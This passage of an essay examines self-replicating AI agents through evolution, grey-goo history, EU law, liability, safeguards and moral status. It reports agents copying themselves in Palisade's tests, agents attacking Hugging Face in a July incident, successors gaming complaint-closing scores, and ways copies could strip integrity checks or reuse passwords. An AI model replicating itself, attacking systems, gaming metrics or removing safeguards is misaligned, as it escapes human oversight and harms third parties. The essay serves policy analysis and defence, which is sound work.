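Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks counts competition between companies as natural selection, while Boudry and Friederich treat it as breeding because people make the choices. Müller and colleagues accept the distinction but expect human control to weaken. Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and finds it plausible that some eventually will, by accident or through malice.

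He does not think uncontrolled replication would end the world, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He expects a long contest in which well-behaved AI systems help to hunt the others. He may be right, but smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone without exterminating humanity.

Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments, including Palisade Research's, as evidence that the danger is near. They say AI systems in these experiments copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. This overstates the result, because the researchers had told the agents to do it and had rented the computers. The experiments show that an ecosystem scenario is becoming technically possible, but they give little evidence about whether one would start on its own.

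The arguments from evolution also depend on copies varying, but an escaped model that only copied its files would remain the model its makers trained. Selection could still act on differences between escaped models, and the best at spreading might replace the rest, but selection would then stop because the remaining copies would all be identical.

Copies could come to differ through edits to the tools, instructions or notes they carry, like the notes passed on in Zhou and Freeman's tests. An agent may survive such edits more easily than a program survives random changes to its code, because a badly worded note seldom stops an agent from working. But the edits cannot give the model much more ability than its weights allow, unless it finds a way to train itself or install a better model.

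Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking whether an AI system can become a lineage. They look for five properties:

- the system can start new instances of itself
- changes to its memory, tools or code persist in later versions
- it has some means of producing variation
- something makes certain variants more successful than others
- it has access to outside resources, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

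The agent on the rented computer has the first and last. A version that rewrote its own instructions before each copy and passed on the changes would have all five as soon as people began removing copies.

### Humans and AI as one reproducing unit

Evolving AI might become part of people rather than escape from them. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has asked when humans and AI could form a single unit that reproduces and evolves, and *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three routes.

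In the first scenario, only the humans evolve. AI systems do not reproduce, but they influence so much of human life that they affect which people have children. In the second, AI systems reproduce as independent lineages and form partnerships with people, as separate microbes once did. In the third, children inherit AI systems from their parents. A rule that every child receives a system derived from the parents' systems would be enough for this, because each human and AI pair would then have offspring that resembled it. Rainey does not mean that AI would enter human DNA.

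The third route would be slow if selection acted only through human births. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, and few people today would want an AI system from 25 years ago. The inherited part would have to last through many changes of model, as a family's accumulated records and settings could.

Businesses could do this much faster. They already vary and compete, but Rainey says they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a company's AI system held its routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar company. Competition would then favour businesses that were good at producing others like themselves, and those businesses might keep employees who did what the AI told them. Fast-food chains already do something like this with an operations manual, although people still write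 the manual and decide where to open the next branch.

Joining a larger unit usually costs its members some independence. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion. His collaborator Michael Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many past transitions reduced autonomy and led to more stable forms of life. But people, unlike mitochondria, care about their autonomy. Both accounts are speculative, but they describe how humans could lose control without any break-in, through steps that could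 each look like ordinary business.

### Harm without evolution

A large population of exact copies can be dangerous even though it cannot evolve. Suppose a company uses 1,000 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misunderstanding a certain kind of unusual instruction. If the agents differ and fail independently, on average about one will misunderstand each such instruction. If they are identical and respond the same way, usually none will misunderstand it, but about one such instruction in 1,000 will mislead all of them at once. The average number of failures is the same, but a company that can cope with one faulty agent may be unable to cope with 1,000.

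Real copies fall between these extremes because they work on different tasks and language models generate text partly at random. Copies can still behave very similarly. In the July incident at OpenAI, nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one research model. If that model had not tended to join in, there might have been no attack serious enough to investigate.

Being identical also makes copies vulnerable. In Lo and Zhao's model, only one of two behaviours succeeds in each generation. A population whose members all choose the behaviour with a 90 per cent chance of success has only about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 generations, but if a tenth of them choose the other behaviour, some always survive. Similarly, a security update that stops one exact copy may stop them all.

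A harmful goal can also pass from a builder to what it builds, most simply through instructions. In Palisade's chain of copies from Canada to India, each agent told the next to replicate. An agent that writes another's harness could include its own goal there. An agent that produces training data might also pass on a preference without anyone noticing, though experiments have so far shown this mostly for simple traits.

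Copies can behave in ways their builder did not intend. For example, an agent might judge its successors by how many customer complaints they close. A successor that closes complaints without solving them would score well and become the starting point for the next. In Lo and Zhao's model, a wrong target like this can persist across generations, and more searching only makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Natural selection in the model can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, but it favours whatever behaviour makes the population grow, which may not be what the customers wanted.

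If copies or their offspring had bodies, they could do harm directly. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots could be dangerous without human-level intelligence, because numbers and cooperation can matter more, as they do for ants and wasps. For now, robots that depend on people for every motor and chip could not reach large numbers without a factory.

### Grey goo

People have worried about runaway replicators before. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a molecule-sized machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of chemicals long before. Drexler used this example to show both the power of doubling and its limits. He also warned that tougher replicators, able to live on almost anything, might reduce the living world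 to dust within days. He called this "gray goo", though it need be neither gray nor gooey. The name was meant to suggest that a replicator could outcompete everything else without being interesting.

In 2000 Robert Freitas, who later co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimated how quickly machines could consume all life by taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as copies of themselves. Such machines would use a great deal of energy and give off heat. He estimated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need some 20 months. Faster machines would run hotter, so people would detect them sooner. The slower scenario would still be a catastrophe, but 20 months would give people far more time to respond than a few days.

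Drexler later changed his emphasis. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing did not need self-replicators, which would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. A desktop factory with specialized machines in fixed positions could make the same products, and it could not replicate out of control. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". He and Phoenix did not rule out a runaway replicator, which somebody might still build as a weapon.

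Forty years after *Engines of Creation* described the grey goo scenario, nobody has built the replicator it requires. Drexler's arithmetic was correct, and so is the arithmetic for software that doubles every three days. But the missing replicator is a good reason to distrust any forecast that starts from a doubling time without showing what will do the doubling. Some later forecasts could still be right, and AI agents have already copied themselves in controlled tests.

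Software replicators face limits broadly similar to those on Drexler's "gray goo". They need chips and electricity, as the goo would need chemicals and energy, and unusual network traffic or power use could expose them, as heat would expose the goo. Software is more limited in one way, because it cannot turn forests into computers. It can spread only to computers that already exist, unless it also gains control of the factories that make them.

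The argument that self-replicators are unnecessary applies only partly to AI agents. A company that wants 1,000 agents can start them from its own control system, so it doesn't need agents that decide for themselves when and where to multiply. But customers want agents that can copy files, rent computers and install programs, so an AI developer cannot leave out these abilities as easily as a factory designer can leave out the machinery for self-replication.

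## Rules written for products and rules written for living things

If developers keep selling agents that have the abilities needed to reproduce, the law will have to deal with the result. European law has detailed rules for both products and genetically modified organisms, and it treats reproduction very differently in the two cases.

### What the law counts as an organism

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which governs the release of genetically modified organisms, defines an organism as "any biological entity capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, defines it similarly but requires that the entity be able to transfer or replicate *genetic material*. The protocol explicitly includes viruses and sterile organisms, so a virus and a mule are both organisms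 in law, though each fails some of the philosophical criteria.

Neither definition mentions metabolism, self-repair or purpose, because lawmakers had a practical reason for regulating organisms. According to the EU directive's preamble, organisms may reproduce after release and cross borders, and the effects may be irreversible. Anyone who wants to release a modified organism must therefore assess the risks, notify a national authority and wait for its consent. Developers are supposed to reduce containment step by step, and only when the previous step has proved safe. If someone releases an organism without permission, the government must make sure the release ends.

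All these reasons apply to a self-copying agent, which can also reproduce, cross borders and be impossible to recall. But these rules don't cover an agent, because it isn't biological and has no genetic material. The agent is capable of replication, so only the word "biological" excludes it from the EU definition.

A xenobot is a cluster of living frog cells, so it probably is an organism. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), on laboratory work with modified micro-organisms, even counts animal cells in culture as micro-organisms. However, both directives regulate an organism only if someone has altered its genetic material, and the xenobots that reproduced differed from ordinary frog tissue only in how their cells were arranged, not in their genome. A xenobot with an added gene that makes it glow could therefore need a permit, while a much better replicator made of unmodified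 cells would not. The Conversation notes that treaties ban any hostile use of xenobots, but that the law on other uses is less clear.

Even the biological definitions are unsettled. Inf'OGM's *The European Union discusses its definition of a GMO* reports that in December 2024 the Netherlands presented a study of how each member state interprets them. According to Applied Microbiology International, a proposed EU Biotech Act would add to the 2001 directive a definition of "micro-organism" that excludes cultured animal and plant cells.

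### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones until a correction in May 2026. Each country has to pass its own law to apply the directive, and by June only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Britain may follow. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that on 8 October the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products.

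Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent to a shopkeeper in Lyon after the new rules take effect. The agent copies itself to his neighbour's computer and deletes her family photographs. The neighbour could claim the cost of recovering them, although she never bought anything from the company. She would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but a court would presume the defect if the company failed to disclose relevant evidence.

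The directive deals with that case fairly well. It would work less well, or not at all, if the facts were slightly different.

- *The victim is a company.* Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover data they use for work.
- *The model was still in testing.* A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.
- *The agent was free, open-source software.* The directive does not apply if the developer supplied it outside any commercial activity.
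- *The copy had changed.* The company could argue that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails for software the company can still update, but it may be unable to update an escaped copy. The neighbour could reply that the agent's ability to change was itself the defect.
- *The copy was still running 11 years after the sale.* Claims normally expire after ten.

The directive also makes a person or company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market responsible as its manufacturer. The rule covers only people and companies, so nobody takes on the manufacturer's role if an agent rewrites its own instructions and installs the new version somewhere else.

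A xenobot would be a product too if a company sold it, since the directive covers all movable things. But if the xenobot assembled offspring from the customer's own frog cells, the seller could say that it had neither made nor supplied the offspring.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, pre-signature version) treats software as a product but excludes information, such as an e-book or bare source code. It makes an exception for a file that directs a 3D printer or another machine to make an object, so a description in von Neumann's sense can be a product in its own right. The preamble also lets countries keep stricter rules for genetically engineered organisms. German law, for example, makes the operator liable for harm caused by an organism's engineered properties, so the victim need not prove a defect.

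The product directive provides for compensation after harm has occurred. It does not require anyone to obtain consent before releasing an agent that can copy itself, or to search for the copies afterwards.

### Harm during testing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so the exception for unreleased products matters a great deal. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, may have the same gap. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A European Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official's reading is sensible as policy, but no court has confirmed it.

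The Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. Her objection is reasonable for products on sale, but the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and does not by itself give Hugging Face a claim for compensation.

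### Liability for animals

Lawyers have long dealt with things that people own but do not fully control. In 2010, Richard Kelley and colleagues proposed that courts borrow from the law on domesticated animals when robots cause harm. Micallef Grimaud (2026) notes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the European Parliament later also saw shortcomings in applying ordinary liability rules to robots that learn from their own experience.

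England's Animals Act of 1971 shows how such a rule might work. Someone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the damage it does, however careful they were. A dog's keeper is liable mainly if the dog has an unusual dangerous characteristic and the keeper knew about it. A similar rule for AI would make a company strictly liable for an agent of a type known to break into other computers. For a more ordinary agent, the company's liability would depend on what its tests and earlier incidents had revealed.

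The Act also keeps an escaped animal's last keeper responsible for it until someone else becomes its keeper. A similar rule for self-replicating AI would be useful because a company could not avoid liability by showing that it had lost control of a copy, which is when victims most need someone to pay.

The comparison works less well for reproduction. Under the Act, anyone who possesses an animal is a keeper, so the owner of an infected computer might become the "keeper" of the copy that had broken into it. A fair rule would have to exclude involuntary hosts. People also know roughly what a tiger or a dog will do, whereas a new model may behave differently from the one released three months earlier. And if thousands of people download the same weights, investigators may be unable to tell whose copy did the damage. (A tiger at large is usually easier to trace.)

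Animal law does at least show that we can recognize that something acts for itself and still send the bill to a human being.

### Rules against replication itself

Other rules address self-replication directly. The oldest came from people worried about grey goo. The Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology organisation, drew up guidelines for molecular machines after a 1999 workshop. One reads, "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

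In 2017 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI. Under Principle 22, systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The word "designed" leaves a large gap, because it excludes systems that could replicate even though they were built for something else, such as bookkeeping.

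A group of Chinese and Western scientists went further in Beijing in March 2024. Their statement of red lines says that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. It limits capability, so an agent could break it without copying itself. Qwen3.6-27B, which made three copies in a row after one prompt in Palisade's test, comes close to breaking it, although people had approved that test and supplied the computers. Strict enforcement might prohibit any capable agent that can run commands on a machine holding its own weights.

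The AI Act is binding, and its preamble mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves". Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce such "systemic" risks, and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code also commits them to managing risks during development, before a model reaches the market, but it does not prohibit self-replication.

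Small models may escape these duties. The law presumes a systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-27B on 36 trillion tokens, as it did an earlier and much smaller Qwen model, the total would be

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

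which is below the threshold. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk too, but it would first have to notice the danger. The largest models are not necessarily the best replicators, because they can run on so few computers.

AI companies also write their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category, meaning the company would study it but had not set a level that would require particular safeguards. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, treated signs of this ability as a reason for stricter security. In 2024, Anthropic replaced that trigger with a checkpoint that led only to more testing. Both companies have signed the EU code, so they must also notify the EU's AI Office of their frameworks.

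| Rule | What it applies to | Is it binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight guidelines | Ability to replicate in nature | No | Developers themselves |
| Asilomar principle 22 | Systems designed to replicate or improve themselves rapidly | No | Nobody |
| Beijing statement | Ability to copy or improve itself without people | No | Nobody |
| AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risks from the most advanced models | The Act is; signing the code is voluntary | The AI Office |
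| Company frameworks | Abilities the company selects | Mostly a promise the company can revise | The company; the AI Office also sees signatories' frameworks |

The AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it, so an obligation to report copying is of little use if the developer has not noticed the copying. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November 2026, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

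### Borrowing safeguards from biology

A replicator would be safer if it could not survive outside its intended surroundings. The Foresight guidelines suggest making machines depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. In 2015 two teams of biologists did something similar with the bacterium *E. coli*, altering it so that it needed an amino acid that people have to supply. In their best strains, they detected no cells that had lost this dependence.

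A growing population of cells needs a growing supply of the amino acid, because each molecule can be in only one cell at a time. An agent would likewise have to depend on something it cannot copy, such as a secret locked inside a chip or a service that the developer can withdraw. A password that the weights need in order to run would not be enough, because an agent that has it can copy it along with the weights, and a thousand copies can then use the same one.

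Companies that keep their weights on their own servers already have a safeguard of this kind, and so did the provider of the remote model in Xie's Dalek. The safeguard is useless once anyone can download the weights. An agent that loses its remote model may also be able to install another, since Claude installed Qwen in Palisade's tests.

Foresight also suggested encrypting a replicator's description so that any copying error would scramble it, and a mutant would fail instead of evolving. In software, a developer can get similar protection by calculating a 256-bit fingerprint of a file and preventing the program from starting if the fingerprint doesn't match. The chance that a random error would go undetected is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

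Although this safeguard prevents evolution, it doesn't prevent multiplication, because an exact copy passes the check every time. An agent that could edit its own software might also remove the check, and every later copy would then lack it. A developer can't seal everything either, because an agent's notes have to change if it is to remember its work. Exact copying does have the advantage that a safeguard built into the weights will not wear away over the generations, as it might in Hintze's mutating models, so long as nobody deliberately removes it.

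Müller and colleagues propose controlling replication from outside. They would "gate replication", treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they do not favour deception or loss of control. A gate might be a rule that data centres need a person's authorization to start a new copy of a powerful agent. Treating variants as genetic material could mean registering them, testing each important change, and recording which model came from which, much as EU law requires people to trace genetically modified crops.

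A large data centre can enforce such a gate, but a television box with no password cannot. Tracing is also harder for files than for crops. A fingerprint identifies an exact copy of a registered model, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely and may leave the model's behaviour the same. Investigators would need tests that recognize related models by their behaviour or by patterns in their weights. If they find only exact copies, they may learn which model escaped but not who let it out, because all the copies are identical.

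### Build tools instead?

Some people would avoid the problem by not building artificial agents at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett advised making "tools, not colleagues". One of his reasons was that machines can be copied. We can trust people's promises partly because they have something to lose if they break them. A machine with a backup has much less to lose, because it could be restored even if it were locked up or dismantled. Dennett thought this made artificial agents poor candidates for responsibility, so a human should remain responsible for what they do.

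In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system, meaning one that has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One part would form theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would output estimates of their uncertainty. The system could also check other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Without access to files or a network, such a system could not copy itself, although a person or another agent could still copy it.

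The writer Gwern Branwen argued against relying on tools in 2016. He thought agents would be more useful because they can act without waiting for a person, and would become more intelligent because they can choose what to investigate and how to use their computing time. People who begin with tools will therefore be tempted to turn them into agents.

A company might turn a tool into an agent to save time. Suppose the tool suggests 200 corrections a day to the company's accounts, and an employee takes a minute to approve each one. She spends three hours and 20 minutes a day on this. If nearly all the suggestions are right, her manager will soon want the software to approve them itself. A short program can turn a question-answering model into an agent without changing the model. It asks the model what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again.

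A promise to build only tools therefore has to cover the harness as well as the model. Branwen's argument is strong evidence of commercial pressure toward agents, and the spread of agents since 2016 supports it, but it doesn't prove that the pressure can't be resisted. Drug companies would make money sooner if they skipped clinical trials, but the law forbids it. Still, a ban on all agents would sacrifice many useful ones and be hard to enforce against anyone with a downloaded model. A narrower rule seems more practical. It would make tools the default for dangerous work and require a separate justification for each power an agent receives, especially the power to start other agents.

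### Would being alive give a machine moral status?

Even if biologists agreed that a self-replicating machine was alive, it would not follow that it had *moral status*, meaning that others should take its interests into account for its own sake. Bacteria are alive, and we kill them by the million when we clean a kitchen. The law already separates being an organism from having protected interests. For example, a 2010 EU directive on animal experiments protects vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not bacteria or plants.

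On one common view, moral status depends on *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A xenobot could be alive and feel nothing, while a computer program might conceivably have feelings without being alive. Reproduction is poor evidence for or against sentience, since the two-line Python program that prints itself surely doesn't suffer.

The philosopher Paul Taylor defended a broader view in *Respect for Nature* (1986), that every organism, even one without feelings, has a good of its own and deserves respect. He did not extend this to machines whose purposes come from their makers. On his view, the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose matters morally, and a colony of robots that made and repaired all its own parts might have a claim to respect that the agent on the rented computer lacks.

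Copying would make any such claims hard to count. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have pointed out that digital minds could multiply very quickly, which would be a problem for a rule such as "one person, one vote". If every copy of an agent had an equal claim to electricity or political power, an agent could increase its share by copying itself.

Moral status does not include an unlimited right to reproduce. Vets neuter cats, even though cats can suffer and their owners love them. If we had good evidence that an AI agent could suffer, we might owe it decent treatment, and perhaps a saved copy of its weights when we shut it down. We could still stop it from installing itself on other people's computers.
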